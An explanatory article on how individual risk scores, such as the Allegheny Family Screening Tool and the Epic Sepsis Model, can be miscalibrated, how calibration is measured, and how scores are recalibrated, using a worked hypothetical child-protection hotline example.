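# Calibrating and explaining individual risk scores for frontline workers

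## What a risk score says about one person, and the ways it can be unreliable

An individual risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a stated event is to happen to a particular person within a stated time. Hospitals use such scores to find patients who may deteriorate, employment offices to find jobseekers who may stay out of work for long, and child-protection agencies to sort reports of abuse and neglect. The model finds patterns in past records with known outcomes and applies them to someone new. Usually a nurse, counsellor or hotline screener then reads the score alongside whatever else they know about the case, often in a hurry, and decides how much weight to give it.

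### A hotline score from 1 to 20

One of the best-documented examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes it as in use. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect. For all other reports, county staff decide whether to "screen in" the referral, which opens an investigation of the family, or "screen out" and dismiss it. The tool is meant only for this decision, which staff make more than 80 times a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

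The screener enters the people named in the call, and software pulls their records from the county's data warehouse. For the second version of the tool, which went live in December 2018, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019) started with 451 candidate variables about the child, the family, the alleged perpetrator and the allegation. They fitted a LASSO regression, a method that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero, and kept 126 of the variables. These include the number of reports about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year, and the mother's age when the child was born.

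The model predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is used as a proxy for harm, which the county cannot observe directly. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains that deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment were too few to model. Over nearly five years, only 21 children had a call to the hotline more than 50 days before such an event. But the agency's own decisions partly determine whether a child is removed. Among children named in referrals between 2010 and 2014, 13% of those screened in entered foster care within two years, against 5% of those screened out. Screeners presumably picked out the more serious cases, and investigations may also have led to removals. The records cannot separate these two effects because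 there is no comparable group of children whom the agency left alone.

Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the substitute against hospital records. Children in high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later medical encounter for injury. The researchers also tested cancer, which the score should not predict. The odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, which was not statistically significant, but among non-Black children it was 1.68, which was significant. So the score does track harm to children, but some of what it tracks is probably not maltreatment.

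The number on the screen is a rank. The model estimates a probability for each child, and the developers then sort the children's records by probability and divide them into twenty equal groups, so each point covers 5% of records. The screener sees the highest score of any child on the referral. Scores of 18 to 20 therefore cover 15% of child records, but the high-risk group of 2019, which required one of those scores and a child aged 16 or under, included 24% of referrals, largely because a family with four children has four chances of a high score.

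A rank also doesn't show how likely the outcome is. In the Allegheny test data, about 55% of referrals where a child scored 20 ended in removal within two years. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar tool with the same 1 to 20 scale in Douglas County, Colorado. In Douglas County, a score of 20 corresponded to a 35% chance of removal, and scores below 9 to less than 5%. The Douglas screen shows these percentages beside the score, but the caseworkers in the recorded meetings discussed only the score.

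In Allegheny County, screeners often see a message instead of a numerical score. Under the 2024 rules, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household brings up the words "high-risk protocol" and sets the default to investigation. A score of 1 to 12, with every child aged seven or older, brings up a low-risk message and sets the default to screening out. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), about 10% of referrals in April 2017 got no score, mainly because the data warehouse held only basic details, such as age, gender and address, on the people involved.

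The worker has information that the model does not. The Douglas County caseworkers weighed how far to trust the person reporting, whether the family was already seeing a counsellor or social worker, which parent's home the child slept at, and what behaviour is normal at a given age. Their tool used nothing from the current report. In one case a child had been hurt in an altercation with her mother, and a caseworker guessed that without the family's earlier record the score "would be a 1". The second version of the Allegheny tool does include the category of the allegation, but that gives far less detail than the caller's description.

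### Probability, calibration and the threshold

A probability here is a number from 0 to 1 that a prediction method attaches to an event. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argued that this is true of every probability, even the one-in-six of a die. Someone chooses which features of the situation to look at, then applies a rule that turns those features into a number. The numbers become useful through calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In Höltgen's general form, predictions p for a set of n cases are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur:

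p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The more familiar test applies the same sum to cases that share a score: of all referrals given 20%, about 20% should end in removal.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores rank people who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%, and the second version of the Allegheny model reached 76%. A score can have either property without the other. Halving every probability from a calibrated model leaves the order of the cases, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the predictions then add up to only half the number of events that occur. Giving every referral the county-wide average probability makes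 the predictions add up to the right total, but the scores no longer distinguish between higher-risk and lower-risk cases.

A decision threshold is the score at or above which the recommended action changes. Suppose a hotline has records of 10,000 past referrals and their outcomes. Its model gives a probability of removal within two years, not a rank, and the agency recommends investigation at 0.25 or above. A new referral gets a raw score of 0.30, so the recommendation is to investigate. "Raw" means that nobody has yet corrected the model's output against what happened in past cases.

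The threshold of 0.25 reflects a judgement about the benefits and harms of investigating. Let B be the benefit of investigating when the child is heading for removal, and C the harm to the family when the child is not. If the probability of removal is p, investigating is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, and the two sides are equal at p = C / (B + C). A threshold of 0.25 therefore implies that B is three times C, so the agency will accept up to three needless investigations for each one that was needed. The formula requires a probability, so it cannot be used with a rank such as "17 out of 20". It also gives misleading results if the probability is miscalibrated. If referrals scored 0.30 actually end in removal 20% of the time, the agency is investigating families whose risk is below its own threshold.

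### Why there is no single true risk

A score of 0.30 is an estimate of the event rate among people who are like the child on the predictors that the developers chose. It doesn't measure something about the child the way a thermometer measures a patient's temperature. Every child belongs to many groups that could be used for such an estimate, and different groups have different event rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's observation that anyone who wants the probability of a single future event must first place it in a suitable class.

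In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) discussed the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Höltgen noted that this figure presumably came from data on women with the same gene mutation. Doctors who also grouped the women by age or family history could have reached a different number without either set of doctors making a mistake. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) argues that the same is true of medicine generally, that valid methods can give one patient very different risks, and that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members.

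More data does not remove the difficulty, because it gives a firmer estimate of the rate in a chosen class without showing which class to choose. Narrowing the class until its members are alike in every respect leaves a class of one, whose rate is either 0 or 1 and unknown until the two years are up. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that practically every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. Dawid started instead from individual risk and asked what group frequencies would have to look like. He arrived at essentially unique values, but only relative to a specified body of information, and usually nobody could compute them.

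Suppose a caller tells the screener that the parent whose record largely determines a child's score moved out last month. The screener can now place the child in a narrower group, for which nobody has counted the outcomes. The screener can then be right to depart from the score, even if it is accurate for the broader group it was based on.

One outcome is therefore very weak evidence about whether a score is accurate, and it can prove a score wrong only if the score is 0% or 100%. Suppose a referral scores 23%, and two years later the child is still at home. About 77 of every 100 referrals with that score should turn out this way. The outcome also barely favours 23% over an estimate of 30%, because the chance of the child staying at home is 0.77 if 23% is right and 0.70 if 30% is right, a ratio of 1.1.

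*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can measure an individual probability, but anyone with enough data can compare a model's average prediction for a large group with how often the outcome occurred. If 40 of those 100 referrals had ended in removal, that would be strong evidence that the model's scores were too low for the group, because with accurate scores and independent cases the count would usually fall between about 15 and 31.

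*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty around a score into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains about the outcome even with the best possible model of the available data, since two children with identical records can have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the estimate itself. It comes from a limited sample, choices in building the model, and using the model where people or measurements differ from those in the training data. A score of 0.30 already expresses the aleatoric part, since it is neither 0 nor 1. It doesn't show the epistemic part, so it looks the same whether it rests on ten similar cases or ten thousand.

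### Five faults behind the word "unreliable"

Workers can follow a score when they should not (overreliance) or reject it when they should follow it (underreliance). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a well-studied form of each. Automation bias is following a tool despite available information that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is ignoring a tool after seeing it err. A general warning that scores can be "unreliable" does not help much with either, because the word covers at least five different faults, which show up in different ways.

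First, the data about a family may be wrong even if the model is sound. After the Allegheny tool launched, a glitch made live database queries return zero for some counts and yes/no fields, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, and screeners followed the faulty ones less often, but some errors moved a referral across the threshold for a "mandatory" investigation.

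Similar errors can occur without a glitch. The second Allegheny version sets a variable to zero when the underlying data is missing, and only some categories have a separate marker for missing data. A parent who was never in jail and a parent whose jail record failed to link can therefore look identical. A duplicate identity number can also hide part of a person's history. Checks on the record itself could reveal such errors: warnings about missing or unlinked data, a later recalculation to compare with the live values, or a list of the main inputs for a screener to review after speaking to the caller.

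A score can also be miscalibrated for people like this one even when the model looks well calibrated overall. Suppose two groups of 100 referrals all score 20%, and 10 children are removed in the first group and 30 in the second. The total of 40 matches the prediction, but the score was too high for the first group and too low for the second. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw a mild case of this. Removal rates among flagged children differed slightly by race, which suggested that non-Black children's scores were too high compared with those of Black children. They accepted the model partly because being flagged multiplied the chance of removal by about the same factor in both groups (3.1 and 3.2), but that doesn't show that the probabilities are right. Miscalibration of this kind can't be detected from a single case, only by comparing predicted and actual events among enough similar people.

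Instability is how much a person's score changes when an equally good model is trained again or built differently. Training on another sample of past cases, or using a tree-based method instead of a regression, can change one person's score a lot while overall performance hardly changes, as Barreñada and colleagues found with ovarian cancer patients. An agency normally deploys one model and sees one score per person, so it can't detect this instability unless someone builds other models and compares their scores for the same person.

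A score can also be unreliable when a case is unlike the training data. Douglas County's model was trained on records from the rest of the Denver area, with none from Douglas County itself. The mismatch in Allegheny County is less obvious. The developers started with 82,211 child records but trained the second version on the 45,801 where the county had investigated, because they wanted to predict removal after an investigation. The tool then scores every eligible referral, including the kinds that screeners used to dismiss. New cases can also become less like the training data over time. When the coding of behavioural-health diagnoses changed, the developers dropped most of those fields. A useful signal would measure how many past cases resemble the new one, or whether any of its values fall outside the range in the training data. The spread between models is a poor substitute, because models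 trained on the same records can give similar scores for an unfamiliar case and all be wrong.

The fifth fault is that a score can be too close to the threshold to settle the decision, even if nothing else is wrong with it. An error of 0.10 in either direction would not change the recommendation for a score of 0.70 but could reverse it for a score of 0.30. Barreñada and colleagues measured this as decision uncertainty, which is the share of models that put a person on the opposite side of the threshold from the majority. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Whether a score has this fault therefore depends on how its distance from the threshold compares with its plausible error.

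Suppose, though, that the invented hotline's 0.30 is exactly right. With C as 1 and B as 3, the expected gain from investigating is 0.30 × 3 − 0.70 × 1, or 0.2, whereas at 0.70 it would be 1.8. The score favours investigation only slightly, so a credible detail from the caller could reasonably outweigh it. But if the model overestimates risk by more than 0.05 for referrals in this range, the recommendation is wrong. The place to look for such an error is the 10,000 past cases.

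## Checking whether the scores match what happened

The invented hotline's 10,000 past referrals can show whether its scores are too high, but only if the developers kept those referrals out of the training data. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues point out in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that a standard logistic regression always gets the average and overall spread of its predictions right on its own training data, even when it handles individual predictors badly. The referrals should also come from the agency that will use the scores, since event rates differ between places, and from recent years, since policies and referral patterns change. When an outcome takes two years to observe, an agency checking its scores in December 2026 can use only referrals from December 2024 or earlier.

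The number on the screen must also be a probability. The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that the nonprofit Eckerd Connects had developed in Florida. The department's portal presented the tool's score, which ran up to 100, as the percentage chance that a child would die or suffer serious injury within two years. Drawing on a *Chicago Tribune* investigation, The Chronicle of Social Change reported that 4,100 children had scores of 90% or more, and Gizmodo that 369 had a score of 100%. If the scores had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 would have died or suffered serious injury. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) lists 108 deaths in one year among children whose families had recent contact with the department, so serious injuries would have had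 to make up nearly all the rest.

Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed only how closely a child matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and that the portal's wording was confusing. According to Associated Press (2017), the department decided to end the $366,000 programme in December 2017, after the tool had also failed to flag children who later died. A similarity score can still rank cases, but it must be converted into a probability before anyone can check its calibration.

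### Predicted and actual removals

The hypothetical hotline's scores are probabilities, so its analysts can sort the 10,000 referrals into bands by score and count the removals in each band. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every referral in a band has the same score.

| Score | Referrals | Predicted removals | Actual removals | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 250 | 300 | 0.06 |
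| 0.15 | 2,500 | 375 | 325 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 1,500 | 450 | 330 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 700 | 350 | 245 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 210 | 150 | 0.50 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,635 | 1,350 | 0.135 |

The new referral from the previous section had a raw score of 0.30. Only 22% of past referrals with that score ended in removal, below the agency's threshold of 25%. With a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, as before, the expected gain from investigating is 0.22 × 3 − 0.78 × 1, or −0.12, whereas the raw score gives 0.2. If the agency followed the raw scores, it would therefore investigate 1,500 families that, by its own standard, it should leave alone unless the caller adds information that raises the estimated risk.

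A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, graphs the same comparison, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The hotline's first point is slightly above the diagonal and the other four are below it, with the highest-scoring point 0.20 below. Many analysts fit a smooth curve to the individual outcomes instead of grouping them into bands, and Van Calster and his co-authors recommend adding confidence limits to the curve.

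The hotline's model still ranks referrals reasonably well. Removal rates rise from each band to the next, and the AUC is 0.72, so an agency that looked only at the AUC would miss the problem. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a real case in *Calibration*. Two models of ten-year heart disease risk, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham model, had nearly the same AUC in 2 million British patients (0.771 and 0.776). But the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 selected 110.

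### Putting a number on the mismatch

The crudest measure compares the averages. The hotline's mean score is 0.1635 and the removal rate is 0.135, so the model predicted 285 removals too many. The calibration intercept and slope give more detail. Analysts take the past outcomes and fit a small logistic regression with the score as its only input:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score, q is the removal rate that best fits the outcomes at that score, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The slope is b, which should ideally be 1. To get the calibration intercept, analysts fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which should be 0.

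For the hotline, the slope is 0.72. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. The intercept is −0.28, so the scores are too high on average, and multiplying all the predicted odds by about 0.76 would bring the predicted total down to 1,350. The direction of the intercept is easy to get wrong, and *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes an intercept above 0 as indicating overestimation, the reverse of what this formula implies.

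Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − oₖ|

where nₖ is the number of cases in band k, N the total, pₖ the score and oₖ the observed rate. For the hotline this is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.07 × 0.15 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0385. The typical referral's score is therefore about four percentage points from the rate in its band. The average is low because half the referrals are in the lowest band, where the gap is one point. It gives no hint that the gap at 0.30 is large enough to reverse a recommendation.

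The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

with yᵢ equal to 1 if case i ended in removal and 0 if it did not. A referral with a score of 0.30 adds 0.49 to the sum if the child is removed and 0.09 if not. Lower is better, and the hotline's score is 0.1095. When all cases in a band share one score, the total splits exactly into three parts:

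Brier = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (nₖ / N)(oₖ − ō)² + Σ (nₖ / N)(pₖ − oₖ)²

0.1095 = 0.1168 − 0.0111 + 0.0039 (with each part rounded)

The first part, uncertainty, depends only on the overall event rate ō, here 0.135. Because of this term, Brier scores from agencies with different event rates are not comparable. For an event that happens to 1% of people, giving everyone a score of 0.01 produces a Brier score of 0.0099, which is close to the perfect score of 0 even though the scores don't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Resolution, which is subtracted, measures how much the observed rates in the bands vary around the average. The last part is called reliability, although a higher value means worse calibration.

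Suppose the hotline gave every referral a score of 0.135. Reliability would be 0, which is perfect, because the score equals the observed rate. Resolution would also be 0, the Brier score would rise to 0.1168, and the AUC would fall to 0.5. Since 0.135 is below the threshold, the hotline would never recommend an investigation. The actual model is miscalibrated but has a better Brier score because its resolution is larger than its reliability term.

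A model can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model had the second-best Brier score (0.141) but the worst expected calibration error (0.118). Its calibration slope of 2.69 shows that its predictions were far too close to the average.

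### From the average to every combination of predictors

Van Calster and colleagues arranged these checks into four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average score equal the overall event rate. Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Moderate calibration, the test from the previous section, requires the score to match the event rate among cases that share that score. Strong calibration requires the score to match the event rate for every combination of predictor values, such as every mix of age, past reports and parental jail time.

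A model can meet one level of calibration and fail the next. In one simulation, the researchers left out a needed transformation of a predictor that behaved like a blood test result. On the training data, the calibration intercept was exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, but the smooth calibration curve departed from the diagonal. In another simulation, the model gave two predictors too much weight and two too little. The errors cancelled out among patients with the same score, so the model was moderately calibrated but gave wrong risks for particular combinations of predictor values.

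A screener would want strong calibration, but almost nobody can verify it. The simulations used four predictors with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the observed rates for the combinations still did not match the predictions. They matched only with ten million patients for each step. The second Allegheny model used 126 variables, which would make more than 10³⁷ combinations even if each had only two possible values. Van Calster and his co-authors call strong calibration utopian and warn that pursuing it leads to overcomplicated models.

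The researchers did prove that, on average, decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are no worse than treating everyone or treating no one. They measure this by net benefit, which is the number of needed interventions minus the number of needless ones, with the needless ones weighted according to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, three needless investigations cancel out one needed one. The hotline's raw scores lead to 2,500 investigations, of which 725 are needed, for a net benefit of 725 − 1,775 / 3, or about 133. Investigating only the two highest bands would give 395 − 605 / 3, or about 193. Giving everyone a score of 0.135 would lead to no investigations and a net benefit of 0, so a model can meet the guarantee without being any help.

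### How a good result can mislead

With 1,500 referrals in the 0.30 band, the 95% confidence interval for the removal rate is about 0.20 to 0.24, entirely below the threshold. If the hotline had only 1,000 referrals in total, the band would contain 150 and the interval would be about 0.15 to 0.29, so the analysts could not tell whether investigation was worthwhile. The top band would have 30 referrals and an interval from 0.32 to 0.68.

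Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance gaps in different bands add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model with the hotline's five scores would have an average ECE of about 0.018 on 1,000 referrals and 0.006 on 10,000. The hotline's ECE of 0.0385 is well above both figures. In the study of self-harm, the intervals were too wide to rank the four models by ECE. The 95% interval was 0.059 to 0.142 for the model with the lowest ECE and 0.096 to 0.183 for the model with the highest.

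Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 cases with the event and 100 without for estimating the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a calibration curve. At the hotline's removal rate, 200 removals would take about 1,500 referrals. For an outcome that happens to 1% of people, 200 events would take 20,000 people.

The choice of bands also affects the measured error. In the hotline's lowest band the model predicted 50 too few removals, and in the next band 50 too many. Merging the two gives 7,500 referrals with 625 predicted removals and 625 actual ones, so their errors cancel and ECE drops from 0.0385 to 0.0285, although no score has changed. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common statistical test of calibration, also depends on the grouping. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it, partly because its p-value shows neither the size nor the direction of an error.

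Bands that look right overall can also contain groups whose errors cancel out, as in the previous section's two sets of 100 referrals. Analysts therefore need to repeat the check separately for the groups that matter. For the malnutrition score, which was already in use across a large healthcare system, researchers compared calibration by race, gender, hospital, type of hospital and insurance. Each further division leaves fewer cases per group, which brings back the problem of small samples.

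### Outcomes that nobody saw

These measures assume that the agency knows what happened in every case, but it often doesn't, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A defendant held in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so the records cannot show whether they would have appeared. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, may be visible only for cases that the agency investigated.

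Suppose the hotline had also dismissed 500 referrals with a score of 0.30 and never learned what happened to the children. If none of those referrals ended in removal, the rate for all 2,000 referrals in the band would be 330 / 2,000, or 16.5%. If all of them did, it would be 830 / 2,000, or 41.5%. The known outcomes are compatible with both rates, and the threshold lies between the two.

Cases with unknown outcomes probably differ from those with known outcomes, because screeners presumably investigate the more worrying of two referrals with the same score. The rate among investigated cases would then overstate the rate among the rest. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the error from using only known outcomes can persist however large the sample. Statistical adjustment could remove this error if the records held everything that influenced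 the decision to investigate, but they rarely do.

An agency can report the range instead of a single figure. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops this approach for losses in the worst cases and shows how to choose which missing outcomes to follow up first. If referrals reach screeners more or less at random, the agency can also check the scores against the cases of the screener who dismisses the fewest. That screener has the fewest missing outcomes, so the check is the least distorted.

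Experts can also estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. It uses ordinary measures for patients with known outcomes and expert estimates for the others. These estimates are imperfect, but without them the check would exclude those patients.

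Even a fully recorded outcome can reflect the agency's response. If an investigation gets a family help that prevents a removal, the record shows a high score and no event, so the score looks too high. *Ground(less) Truth* cites research showing that models built on such records underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help.

### Outcomes that stand in for something else

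The hotline checks its scores against removals, but the agency's real concern is harm. Suppose one district removes half of all seriously harmed children, another removes a quarter, and neither removes anyone else. If a child in each district has a 40% chance of serious harm, the first has a 20% chance of removal and the second has a 10% chance. Scores of 20% and 10% would pass every test in this section, but a screener who read them as the risk of serious harm would wrongly think the second child was half as likely to be harmed.

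Using workers' own ratings as the outcome causes a similar problem. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares case notes from 2,000 child-welfare cases in Washington State with the risk assessment forms for the same cases. In 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk on that item. The researchers then built a model of the overall risk rating, and the predictor with the highest odds ratio was the parent's cooperation with the agency, which caseworkers score from their own impressions. A model calibrated to that rating would partly predict how well the parent and the worker got on.

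A calibration plot can't reveal this kind of error because it compares the score with the substitute outcome. The agency has to look for separate evidence of harm, such as the hospital injuries the Allegheny developers used.

### What can change at a new site

Calibration can fail badly when a model is used in a new place, as happened with a model of coronary artery disease. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients with chest pain at 18 European and American centres, where 31% had the disease. Other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, where 44% did. Van Calster and colleagues reported in 2019 that the model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common there. The calibration intercept was −1.04, meaning that the predicted odds were on average nearly three times too high, and the slope was 0.63. Re-estimating the model's weights on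 the Innsbruck data improved the match.

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model produces a warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and judged both its discrimination and its calibration poor in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on the developer's fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

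Part of the gap came from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers restricted the data to what was available before any treatment or tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7.6% of alerts at two Houston emergency departments in 2023 were followed by sepsis within six hours.

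Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was now between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so the same score still meant different things at different systems, even after local adjustment. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still had the old one.

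According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the new score runs from 0 to 100 but is "not an absolute probability", so a nurse who sees 30 should not read it as 30%. The measured performance also depended heavily on what counted as a case. When the researchers used one peak score per hospital stay, the AUC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour through the stay, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hour-by-hour result is closer to a nurse's experience of the alerts.

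Child-protection hotlines face the same choice. The Allegheny screener sees the highest score of any child on the referral, and a check that treats each child as a separate case does not show whether that highest score is calibrated.

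## Correcting the scores, overall and for subgroups

The hypothetical hotline's model ranks referrals reasonably well but overstates the risk of many of them, so its analysts can keep the model and correct only its output. This correction, called recalibration, is fitted after training and maps raw scores to probabilities that match observed frequencies. Methods range from estimating a single number to rebuilding the model. More complex methods can fix more kinds of error, but they need more past cases and can make the scores worse if there are too few.

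### Five ways to correct a score

An intercept shift adds the same amount to the logit of every score, where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). According to *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models*, it suits cases where the event seems to be more or less common than in the original data. The method assumes that the scores need no other correction. For the hotline, the shift is −0.28, the calibration intercept from the previous section. This corrects the predicted total but lowers every score, including those in the lowest band, which were already slightly too low. After the shift, the scores in that band predict about 190 removals, but 300 happened.

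Temperature scaling also estimates one number, T, and divides every logit by it. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The method assumes that scores are too extreme or too close to 0.5 but correctly centred, so it cannot change a score of 0.50, even though only 35% of hotline referrals with that score ended in removal. The method would change almost nothing at the hotline, where the best-fitting T is almost exactly 1 because some score bands need a higher value and others a lower one.

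Some models come with a temperature already set. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested TabICLv2, a neural network pretrained on simulated tables that predicts risks from an organisation's records without further training. Its developers set the temperature to 0.9. In simulations with 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, predictions had roughly the right average, intercept and slope in only 8% to 13% of samples at that setting, compared with 62% to 71% at a temperature of 1.0.

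Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, estimates both an intercept and a slope. It assumes that the model weighs its predictors correctly relative to one another, but that all the weights may be too large or too small. Suppose the hotline's analysts fit it on a random half of the 10,000 referrals and keep the rest for checking. They get:

logit(new) = −0.62 + 0.725 × logit(old)

The new referral's raw score of 0.30 has a logit of −0.85. Multiplying it by 0.725 and subtracting 0.62 gives −1.23, which converts to a probability of 0.23.

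| Raw score | Observed rate | Intercept shift | Temperature scaling | Logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The referral is now just below the threshold of 0.25, so the recommendation changes to not investigating. Across the 10,000 referrals, recommended investigations fall from 2,500 to 1,000, and the net benefit rises to about 193.

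Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. It assumes only that higher scores mean equal or higher risk, without requiring a straight line on the logit scale. With all 10,000 referrals, it would give each band its observed rate. Suppose instead that the hotline had 1,000 referrals, with 25 removals among the 70 scored 0.50 and 10 among the 30 scored 0.70. The rate would then be lower in the higher band (0.33 against 0.36), so isotonic regression would merge the two bands and give all 100 referrals a score of 0.35, leaving the screener unable to tell the bands apart.

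The first three methods don't change the ranking. If one referral has a higher raw score than another, adding a constant to both logits or multiplying both by a positive number keeps it higher, so the AUC stays the same. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it can create ties, which may change the AUC slightly. None of these methods can fix the order if the model ranks people wrongly.

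Refitting can change predictors' weights by different amounts because it estimates each one again. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* compares refitting with logistic recalibration, using a model for couples starting fertility treatment. Logistic recalibration shrank every weight by about a quarter, so the weight for injecting sperm directly into the egg, compared with standard IVF, fell from 0.216 to 0.161. Refitting took it to −0.006, so the new data gave almost no support for using this predictor.

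### Choosing a method and finding enough cases

*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) matches each kind of error to the smallest correction that fixes it. Errors in the overall level or spread need logistic recalibration, and a bent calibration curve needs a flexible correction such as isotonic regression. If people with the same score but different characteristics have different event rates, the model needs retraining or more information, because correcting the score alone would still give them all the same score. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a sequence of statistical tests for deciding how much updating the data justify, from none to a full refit. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, however, neither that procedure nor routine refitting ever beat simple recalibration, and both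 often needed much more data to perform as well.

Even simple recalibration can make risk predictions less accurate. Ebrahim simulated patients whose true risks were known and measured the average gap between predicted and true risk. In one scenario with a model built on 500 patients, logistic recalibration on 100 more raised this gap from 0.015 to 0.035. Isotonic regression did worst, whether it used 100 or 500 patients for recalibration. Recalibrating on 500 patients also did slight harm when the original model was built on 3,000 patients from the same population.

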